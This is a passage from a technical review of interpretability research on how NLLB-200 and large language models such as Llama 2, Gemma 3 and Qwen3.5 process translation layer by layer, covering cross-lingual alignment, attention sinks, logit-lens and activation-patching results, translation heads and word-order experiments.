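The value at layer 11 equals the uncorrected average for the same languages, so the curve seems to be uncorrected for shared components. Some of the rise could therefore come from all the vectors crowding together, regardless of meaning. The ratio of distances is less sensitive to crowding, which shrinks both distances. This ratio also rose through the encoder, with an abrupt change at layer 6 after the language averages were removed. Concrete concepts aligned earlier than abstract or ambiguous ones.

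At layer 11, words for the same concept become slightly less similar across languages, but different concepts also move further apart, so the lower cosine similarity doesn't mean that the concepts are harder to distinguish. Mathewson attributes the drop to verbs and pronouns and suggests that the last layer brings back grammatical detail for the decoder. Similarity scores can't confirm this. Voita and colleagues found that the encoder of a system for one language pair keeps much of a word's identity up to the top layer. This is compatible with strong alignment between languages if "soup" and "Suppe" are close together and far from other words.

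Layer 0 is described as surface form partly because its alignment is low, but colour words suggest that it already has some shared structure. In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that languages acquire basic colour terms in a set order, with black and white first and purple, pink and orange among the last. The main direction of variation in NLLB's colour vectors followed this order with a rank correlation of 0.81 at layer 0, 0.96 at layer 7 and 0.93 at layer 11. These figures are based on only ten terms, and word length explains part of the pattern at the last layer.

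### From words to sentences

Mathewson's method puts every word in the same place in the same English sentence, so it does not test word order, agreement or negation in any other language. "Dog", "bite" and "man" could each align perfectly between English and Zulu while the encoder represented who bit whom differently in the two languages, and the method could not detect the difference. The sentence also doesn't show which meaning of an ambiguous English word is intended. "Bark", "lie" and "fly" scored low, probably because other languages have separate words for their different senses.

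Kudugunta and colleagues used real sentences, but their averages over tokens may mostly reflect the topic. A stricter test would use pairs such as "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", and check at each layer whether each sentence is closer to its own translation than to the other sentence's translation.

*TransAlign* (2025) provides some evidence about words inside real sentences. It fine-tuned NLLB's encoder to match words with their translations, so that labels on words in one language could be carried over to another. The resulting aligner averaged 80.0 on two word-labelling benchmarks, compared with 78.7 for AccAlign, an aligner built on a sentence encoder. These averages cover languages that both models had seen in pretraining. Versions based on NLLB models with 600 million and 3.3 billion parameters scored 78.3 and 78.0. NLLB's vectors are therefore a good starting point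 for matching words, but the fine-tuning may have added some of the alignment.

### Translations from intermediate encoder layers

DecoderLens tests whole sentences by giving the decoder the output of an intermediate encoder layer instead of the last one. Langedijk and colleagues applied it to the 600-million-parameter NLLB model, using 1,012 sentences and translating between English and three languages with plenty of training data (French, Italian and Dutch) and two with little (Xhosa and Zulu). They number the encoder layers from 1 to 12, so their layer 11 is Mathewson's layer 10.

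One French sentence said that more than 4,000,000 people had gone to Rome for a funeral, "enterrement" in French. The decoder produced these English translations:

| Encoder layer | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 people are in the process of getting their hands on the car. |
| 3 | More than 4 000 people are being sent to Rome for their own country. |
| 5 | More than 4 000 people have been to Rome for the entertainment. |
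| 6 | More than 4 000 000 people have gone to Rome for the funeral. |
| 12 | More than four million people went to Rome for the funeral. |

The output from layer 1 is fluent but almost unrelated to the source. At layer 5, "enterrement" becomes "entertainment", a similarly spelled word with a different meaning. By layer 6 the translation is essentially correct, and later layers mainly change the wording.

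Other sentences changed in a similar way across the layers. For an English sentence about a man who appeared on a shopping channel in late 2017, layer 4 gave a French sentence about a television channel being put up for sale. The event was correct at layer 5, "shopping" appeared at layer 7, and "late" appeared at layer 11. Across the test set, the first half of the encoder produced many repeated words. Repetition fell to a normal level around the middle layers, where translation quality also rose most. For languages with plenty of data, the translations stayed closer to the source word order than human translations did.

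The decoder can thus produce a reasonable translation about halfway up, well before single words are most closely aligned across languages. The two results measure different things, since the decoder can translate despite some differences between languages as long as the content is still identifiable.

Translation into Xhosa and Zulu did not improve as rapidly in the middle layers. Mathewson notes that NLLB's encoder receives a tag only for the source language, while the decoder receives the target language. The encoder therefore computes the same vectors for an English sentence whether the system translates it into French or Zulu. If layer 6 gives good French and poor Zulu, that layer must contain the sentence's meaning, and the difference must arise in the decoder. Kudugunta and colleagues observed that representations of English diverged by target language, but for the same reason this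 cannot happen in NLLB's encoder.

Langedijk and colleagues suggest that the decoder behaves unpredictably with inputs it never received in training, and they call the mismatch between layers representational drift. A learned correction like the tuned lens's could reduce this drift, but they did not train one. Without one, DecoderLens can show that information is available by a certain layer, but the information may be present earlier.

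### Attention to the end of the sentence

Researchers also use cross-attention weights to study which source words NLLB's decoder relies on, often averaging them over many sentences. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, found that most of the weight does not fall on words at all. They translated 1,000 English sentences into four African languages and added up the weights over all heads, decoder layers and steps. The shares, in per cent, were:

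| Target language | Content | Punctuation | Language tags | Special tokens, mainly the end-of-sentence marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 16.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 78.1 |
| Kikuyu | 9.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 86.6 |
| Somali | 13.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 82.3 |
| Luo | 9.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 85.7 |

In German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, content received 17% to 20%. Some passages of the paper contradict this table with very different figures, such as 40% to 45% for language tags.

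An attention sink is a token that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its content. Because attention weights add up to one, a head must put its weight somewhere even when no source token is useful. The end marker is a convenient default because it appears in every sentence. This explanation is plausible, but the weights alone do not establish it. The encoder could also store a summary of the sentence at the marker, in which case attending to it would give the decoder useful information.

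The sink distorts averaged attention maps because it dominates them in every language, so real differences in how the decoder reads the source words become hard to see. Mutisya and Mugane set the weights on non-content tokens to zero and rescaled the rest:

aᵢ* = mᵢaᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼaⱼ

Here aᵢ is the weight on token i, and mᵢ is 1 for content tokens and 0 for all others. If "soup" has a weight of 0.08, "good" 0.02, the full stop 0.05 and the end marker 0.85, the corrected weights are 0.8 for "soup" and 0.2 for "good".

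The correction never changes which content word has the highest weight at a single step, but it does change averages over steps. If 99% of the weight at some step is on the marker, the correction multiplies the remaining 1% by a hundred, so that step counts as much in the average as one where most of the weight was on content words. This could add noise to the corrected maps.

Mutisya and Mugane measured how evenly attention was spread over the source tokens, on a scale where 100% is perfectly even. The correction raised the score from 36.7% to 70.7% when the decoder received the correct preceding words, and from 28.7% to 53.8% when it relied on its own output. Removing one dominant token will make almost any distribution more even, so the rise alone is weak evidence about translation.

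They also stress that the gap between the two conditions grew from 8.0 to 16.9 points, but as a share of the higher score it hardly changed, from 22% to 24%. They interpret the gap as more diffuse attention when the decoder relies on its own output, but by their definition a lower score means more concentrated attention.

Their finding about Somali is also doubtful. They report that Somali combines the most widely spread attention of the four languages with a strong focus on nearby words, and they link this to its verb-final word order. They measure the spread as entropy, which is 6.89 bits for Somali and 6.50 to 6.80 for the others. But the source sentences averaged 22.4 tokens, and attention over that many tokens cannot average more than about 4.5 bits, so these figures must measure something else. Somali is also only slightly ahead of Kikuyu on both measures, and Kikuyu has the same basic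 word order as English. Turkish and Hindi also put the verb last, so repeating the calculations for them would better test whether word order matters.

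## How large language models translate, layer by layer

NLLB-200 processes the source sentence in its encoder and generates the translation in its decoder. Most large language models have only a decoder and translate by continuing a prompt, so the same layers process the source text and generate the translation. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 suggest that the target language, the word order and the meaning start to determine the output at different layers. In some models, English words appear in the middle layers during translation between two other languages. Researchers disagree about whether this means the models work in English.

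### One stack of layers for both languages

A prompt for translating the French word "fleur" ("flower") into Chinese might list four French words with their Chinese translations, then give "fleur", the label for Chinese and an opening quotation mark. The next token should be 花. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "fleur" cannot depend on later tokens.

The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, the quotation mark. This vector starts with no information about flowers, so attention has to bring it over from "fleur", and each layer can use only what the layers below have computed at that position. A decoder-only model therefore has to interpret "fleur" early enough to leave some layers for choosing the Chinese word. In an encoder-decoder system, every decoder layer can use the encoder's finished top-layer vectors.

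### English words in the middle layers of Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. English makes up 89.7% of the models' training text and Chinese 0.13%, which is still 2.6 billion tokens. They applied the logit lens to the last position after every layer while the models translated a word, repeated a word or filled a gap in a sentence. For Chinese, they chose 139 single-token words with single-token English equivalents, so they could read the probability of each word in both languages directly.

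When the models translated from German, French or Russian into Chinese, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word overtook it and rose steeply over the last five layers. The pattern was similar for all three model sizes and for the gap-filling task. In the largest model, Wendler and colleagues distinguished three phases of translation:

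| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Uncertainty over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can be at most about 15 bits. The early layers are close to that maximum, so they show almost no preference for any token. Token energy measures how closely a vector lines up with the directions that the output stage uses to score tokens.

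English was less prominent when the models only had to repeat a word. For Chinese, the probability of the correct word rose alongside that of its English equivalent, or even ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues suggested that tokenisation might explain this, because all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

### English words or concepts close to English

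One interpretation is that Llama 2 translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into 花. Wendler and colleagues preferred the interpretation that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower rather than a word in any language, although that representation is closest to English words. It is hard to distinguish the two with the logit lens, because it turns every vector into a ranking of words.

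An invented example with three units shows how English could appear first in the logit lens even if the model never translates into English. Suppose the output stage scores "flower" with the vector (0.8, −0.6, 0) and 花 with (0.6, 0.8, 0). The first unit represents the concept, the second the language, and the third has no effect on the next word. A middle-layer vector of (5, 0, 12) scores 4 for "flower" and 3 for 花, even though its language unit is zero. The 12 does not affect these logit lens scores. If later layers change the vector to (3, 4, 0), the score for "flower" falls to 0 and the score for 花 rises to 5.

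The low token energy in the middle layers fits this account, since it implies that much of each vector has no immediate effect on the choice of word. But that part could hold information about the context while the concept still has an English form. Distinctions that English lacks would be a better test. German "du" and "Sie" correspond roughly to French "tu" and "vous", but English has only "you". If a model preserves this distinction when translating from German to French, its middle layers must carry more than the English word.

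### Moving the language and the concept between prompts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to find out when the target language and the concept start to affect the output. In one of their examples, prompt A asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and prompt B asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They ran both prompts through the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and replaced the vector at B's last position with the one from A, at one layer at a time. Over 200 such pairs, the most likely output changed as follows:

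| Layer of the replacement | Output in the example |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) |
| 12 to about 16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) |
| about 16 to 31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) |

Between layers 12 and 16, the vector from A makes the output Italian, but later layers still take the concept "lemon" from the rest of prompt B. From about layer 16, the vector also determines the concept. The model therefore determines the output language a few layers before the concept.

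Dumas and colleagues tested two explanations. The model could represent the concept separately from the language, or it could tie the concept to the input language and use a different procedure for each pair of languages. They averaged the vectors for the same concept from five prompts, with source words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They inserted the average at the position of the French word in prompt B, at a chosen layer and all the layers above it.

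Averaging leaves the concept intact and blends the languages if each vector is the sum of a concept part and a language part, but should produce an incoherent mixture if the two parts are inseparable. The model still produced the right Chinese word when the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15, and gave it a higher probability than when the vectors came from a single prompt. Averaging different prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so the improvement seems to come from combining languages, perhaps because this cancels out errors specific to each one.

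Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in several other models, including Aya 23, a model designed to be multilingual, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They also inserted the averaged vectors into a prompt that asked for dictionary definitions instead of translations, and the models defined the right concept about as well as when the prompt contained the word itself.

These results are strong evidence that the languages share a component that the model can use, but they do not show whether this component is English. None of the five source words was in English, but if the model converted each into something like "book", their average would also be something like "book" and the experiment would work just as well. The concepts were also simple, and Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test words such as "Waldeinsamkeit", the German word for a feeling of being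 alone in the woods, which has no close equivalent in many languages.

### Attention heads that control whole-sentence translation

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied sentences instead of single words, and attention heads instead of whole layers. They tested models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama families, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The models translated both ways between English and ten other languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof.

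A normal prompt contained five sentences with their translations and then a new sentence, but no instructions. The researchers corrupted this prompt in two ways. They hid the target language by replacing the example translations with correct translations into a mixture of other languages. They hid the need to preserve meaning by replacing the example translations with unrelated sentences in the target language.

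They then ran a corrupted prompt, replaced the output of one head with its average over normal prompts, and calculated

Δ = log p(y | corrupted prompt, head replaced) − log p(y | corrupted prompt)

where y is the correct next token. If the replacement raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.2, Δ is 0.69. Because a sentence has many tokens, they measured this at the token where the normal and corrupted prompts led to the most different predictions. Using the first token instead identified many of the same heads.

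Only five to ten heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same in every translation direction. The heads that restored the target language, which the researchers call language heads, were mostly different from those that restored the meaning, called translation heads. About 23% of the heads in the top 5% of each group were also in the top 5% of the other (a Jaccard index of 0.13), compared with about 5% expected by chance.

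### Steering and removing the heads

To test whether these heads were sufficient for translation, Lasnier and colleagues gave the models a sentence without examples, instructions or a target language. They added the heads' average outputs from normal prompts to the models' vectors as each token was generated. With about 1% of the heads from each group, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 translated about as well as it did with explicit instructions. Using only one group gave poor results.

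They also tested whether the heads were necessary by setting their outputs to zero in a prompt with explicit instructions. Removing 1% of the heads was enough to do substantial damage, and the effect depended on the direction:

| Heads removed | English into another language | Another language into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Quality collapses, and sentences switch between languages | Quality falls gradually, and the output stays in English |
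| Translation heads | Quality falls gradually, with repeated source text and poor translations | Quality falls sharply, but the output stays in English |

Removing randomly chosen heads did less damage. The researchers suggest that the model defaults to English because of its training data, and that the language heads have to override this default to produce another language.

The steering vectors for the translation heads cannot contain the meaning of any particular sentence, because they are averages over many sentences and the same vectors work for every new one. They probably convey that the output should match the source, while other parts of the model supply the content. This would explain why vectors from one language pair worked almost as well for others, except in some cases involving Wolof, which the model handles poorly.

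The language heads' vectors are easier to interpret than the translation vectors. Lasnier and colleagues passed vectors from a smaller Gemma model to its output stage. The strongest language head's vector for French produced words such as "French" and "Quebec", and its vector for Swahili produced "Tanzania" and "Kenya", while the translation vectors produced unrelated fragments in many scripts. These experiments separate the choice of language from the instruction to preserve meaning. They cannot show whether translation from French into Chinese passes through English, because every translation tested was into or out of English.

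### When word order is settled

A translator also has to decide which part of the sentence comes next. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tested this with mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters and balanced multilingual training data, and the 8-billion-parameter versions of Aya Expanse and Llama 3. Its three datasets contrasted languages by whether the adjective comes before or after the noun, whether the order is subject–verb–object or subject–object–verb, and whether a modal verb such as "must" comes before or after the main verb.

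In one example, Llama 3 receives a prompt to translate "I saw the green car" into French, which stops after the French for "I saw the". The correct next word is "voiture" ("car"), because "green" follows the noun in French. The researchers replaced vectors from this prompt with those from a prompt to translate "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the next word is "rode" ("red"). From layer 14, the most likely output became "verte", French for "green", so the model had adopted the Dutch word order but kept the French language and the original phrase. From layer 17 it became "groene", Dutch for "green", and from layer 19 it became "rode".

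For each model and dataset, the paper reports the layer where replacement most increased the probability of each type of output. The table shows the increase in brackets. "Order" means that only the word order changed, "language" means that the order and language changed, and "concept" means that the order, language and concept all changed.

| Dataset and number of sentences | Model | Order | Language | Concept |
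|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrases (197) | mGPT | 7 (0.02) | 12 (0.12) | 19 (0.23) |
| | Aya Expanse | 11 (0.10) | 19 (0.52) | 31 (0.65) |
| | Llama 3 | 14 (0.09) | 16 (0.21) | 25 (0.55) |
| Subject, verb and object (154) | mGPT | 7 (0.00) | 12 (0.04) | 19 (0.09) |
| | Aya Expanse | 15 (0.07) | 16 (0.27) | 29 (0.41) |
| | Llama 3 | 14 (0.08) | 14 (0.11) | 27 (0.31) |
| Modal verbs (31) | mGPT | 7 (0.00) | 12 (0.07) | 23 (0.35) |
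| | Aya Expanse | 18 (0.06) | 19 (0.37) | 29 (0.63) |
| | Llama 3 | 15 (0.05) | 16 (0.19) | 31 (0.57) |

*Separating Syntax from Language* concludes that word order comes before language in eight of the nine cases. But the three results for mGPT are weak support, because the effect on word order alone is close to zero. Word order comes first in five of the other six cases, but by only one layer in three of them. The largest gap is eight layers, for noun phrases in Aya Expanse.

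The samples are also small. The 17,730 prompts repeat the same simple content because they come from combining the 197 noun phrases with different source and target languages. The modal-verb results rest on 31 sentences. Each prompt also included one translated example from the same dataset, so the model may have copied the order of that example instead of applying a general rule. In a check with 27 more natural sentences, mGPT and Aya Expanse tended to follow the same sequence, but the paper leaves a proper test to future work.

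The layer with the strongest effect on the concept does not reliably show when the model determines it. Near the top of the network, the vector at the last position is almost a finished prediction, so replacing it changes the whole prediction at once. In the French–Dutch example, the concept was already dominant by layer 19.

Part of the effect on word order comes from individual attention heads. Replacing the output of head 25 in layer 14 of Llama 3, or head 0 in layer 15 of Aya Expanse, shifted the model's output towards the other prompt's word order and only weakly towards its language. In mGPT, the effect was spread over several heads. Inserting a head's average output from another target language changed predictions more when that language had a different word order, though the effect was small and mostly absent for German in two of the models.

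The word-order experiments also suggest that Llama 3 does not translate by first forming a whole English phrase. When it translated the German "roten Apfel" ("red apple") into French, the logit lens showed that it favoured the English word "apple" before producing "pomme rouge", which begins with the noun. When it translated from French to German, it favoured "red" before producing the German phrase. A whole English phrase would start with "red" in both cases. The model could still be using English one word at a time, after deciding which part comes next. In mGPT, no English words appeared in the middle layers.

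### Features shared between languages

If shared representations depend on English, a model trained without English should not develop them. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20% to 90% of the mixtures, except for one model trained only on the other four languages.

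Like a sparse autoencoder, a cross-layer transcoder has a dictionary of features, but it reconstructs the outputs of feed-forward networks rather than its own input. Each feature is computed from the input to one layer's feed-forward network and helps reconstruct the outputs of that network and the ones in all later layers. This makes it easier to trace how a feature in one layer influences features in later layers.

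For each feature, Harrasse and colleagues took the text sequences that activated it and calculated the share pₗ in each language l. They then calculated the entropy −Σ pₗ log pₗ, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again near the output. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. The researchers also found the pattern in a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, but not in their four-layer models.

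A feature that responds to commas could score nearly 1, so a high score does not show that a feature represents the same meaning in every language. Harrasse and colleagues therefore also traced which features influenced the answers to particular prompts, such as lists of weekdays or seasons. They found groups of features in the middle layers that several languages shared. These examples are better evidence of shared meaning than the averages, but they cover only a few types of sentence.

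English was not necessary for languages to share features, but as the proportion of English in the training data increased, the overlap between other languages' features and those for English rose from 77% to 84%. Tokenisation also mattered, because the tokeniser often split Arabic words into small fragments that the first few layers had to put back together before the model could process their meaning.

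The late layers contained a few features that were active on at least half of the tokens in one language. Setting these to zero and adding another language's features made the model more likely to output the word in that other language, although a complete switch usually required further changes. English had fewer such features than other languages, which agrees with Lasnier and colleagues' finding that removing language heads does not stop a model from producing English.

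In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used the same type of transcoder on a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They extracted 30 million features and traced how they influenced one another. According to Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits, or chains of connected features. This extends the evidence for sharing across languages beyond small research models.

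Papers that cite Anthropic's study describe the role of English in its results differently. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites it as evidence that English is often the default internal representation, whereas Harrasse and colleagues cite it as support for English being the default output language. A model could produce English by default without representing concepts in English. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successful cases. They checked the circuits they found by changing features in the original model.

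### Why measurements of the internal language disagree

The apparent role of English also depends on how researchers look for it. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same vectors in up to 12 models and 27 languages. When Llama 2 translated words between languages other than English, the logit lens often gave English words a high probability. The effect was weaker in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three models.

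They then used exam questions in many languages, which have no fixed list of possible next words. They generated short continuations from the middle layers, first with the logit lens and then with the tuned lens, and identified the language of each continuation automatically. A third method fitted one cluster to each language's vectors at each layer and calculated which cluster a new vector most probably belonged to, without producing any words.

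In the upper half of the network, the logit lens showed much more English than the other two methods. The logit lens and the clusters differed most in moderately multilingual models, such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, both assigned little probability to English.

Each of these methods has its own bias. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it may convert an English-like vector into the target language. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for that reason. The cluster method may place a vector with French because the vector records that the prompt is in French, even if the concept has an English-like form. The logit lens leaves out everything in the vector that does not affect the next word. Bayazit and colleagues concluded that the methods reveal different aspects of processing and do not identify a single internal language.

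English is prominent in models trained mostly on English but much less so in more multilingual ones, and languages can share features without relying on English. The claim that multilingual models in general "think in English" is therefore too strong. Even Llama 2 may be using concepts that it represents close to English words, which fits the evidence at least as well as a hidden translation into English.

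### Disagreements about the order of steps

The logit lens and activation patching seem to disagree about whether language or meaning comes first, but both results can be true of the same model. The logit lens shows the concept in English well before the Chinese word appears, while activation patching shows the output language taking effect before the concept. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the last position could receive the instruction to write Chinese by layer 12 and the concept of a flower by layer 16. The concept would then make "flower" the most likely word until the final layers use the stored instruction to select 花. Patching can detect the instruction as soon as it affects the output, whereas the logit lens shows only which word each layer's vector makes most likely.

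Another disagreement concerns factual questions. In *XGLM*, a multilingual language model, *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that the last position first encodes the relation, such as "capital of", and then the language. The model then applies both to the subject and retrieves the answer. Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the order they found in translation, where language comes before concept. That is true if the relation counts as the concept, but if the answer does, language comes first in both cases. Patching from one word translation prompt to another cannot show when the model encodes the relation, because the relation is the same in every prompt.

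The positions of the attention heads suggest a similar sequence. In Llama 2 7B, three of the five strongest translation heads that Lasnier and colleagues found for English–Chinese are in layers 9 and 12. Four language heads that they compared with earlier work are in layers 12, 14, 16 and 30. This would fit a model that first detects the translation task, then identifies the target language and then retrieves the concept. But the language head in layer 30 also shows that the choice of language involves more than one step, and a head this near the output may help turn an earlier choice into a word.

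### Larger and newer models

Some of these results hold across a wide range of model sizes. The English words appeared at similar relative depths in Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and averaging concepts across languages also worked in the largest of them. The evidence for a separate word-order stage comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the test without English used a model with about 178 million. Anthropic's study shows that a commercial model can share circuits between languages, but it does not show that the model determines word order, language and meaning in the same sequence as Llama 3.

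Models differ in the balance of languages in their training data as well as in size. This balance changes how much English appears, and developers often do not disclose it. Most of these experiments require access to the model's weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat them on closed models.

Recent changes in architecture may affect comparisons between layers even more. Many leading open models are now hybrids, which combine ordinary attention layers with recurrent ones. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared four hybrids with similar non-hybrid models, using a version of CKA that approximately matches the tokens of translated sentences. In the non-hybrid models, similarity to English rose smoothly towards the middle layers and fell near the output. In the hybrids, it changed abruptly around the ordinary attention layers, especially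 the first.

Alignment was also usually lower in the hybrids. Qwen3.5 was less aligned with English than its non-hybrid counterpart in 10 of 13 languages, and the hybrid Granite model was less aligned than its counterpart in all 13, but the results for OLMo were mixed. The paired models sometimes differed in size or training, so the architecture may not explain every difference. Bandarkar and colleagues did not test which layers control the target language or the concept. Repeating the patching experiments on Qwen3.5 would show whether the model also sets these mainly around its ordinary attention layers. If it does, layer numbers from Llama 2 or Llama 3 would be of little use for predicting where this happens in Qwen3.5.
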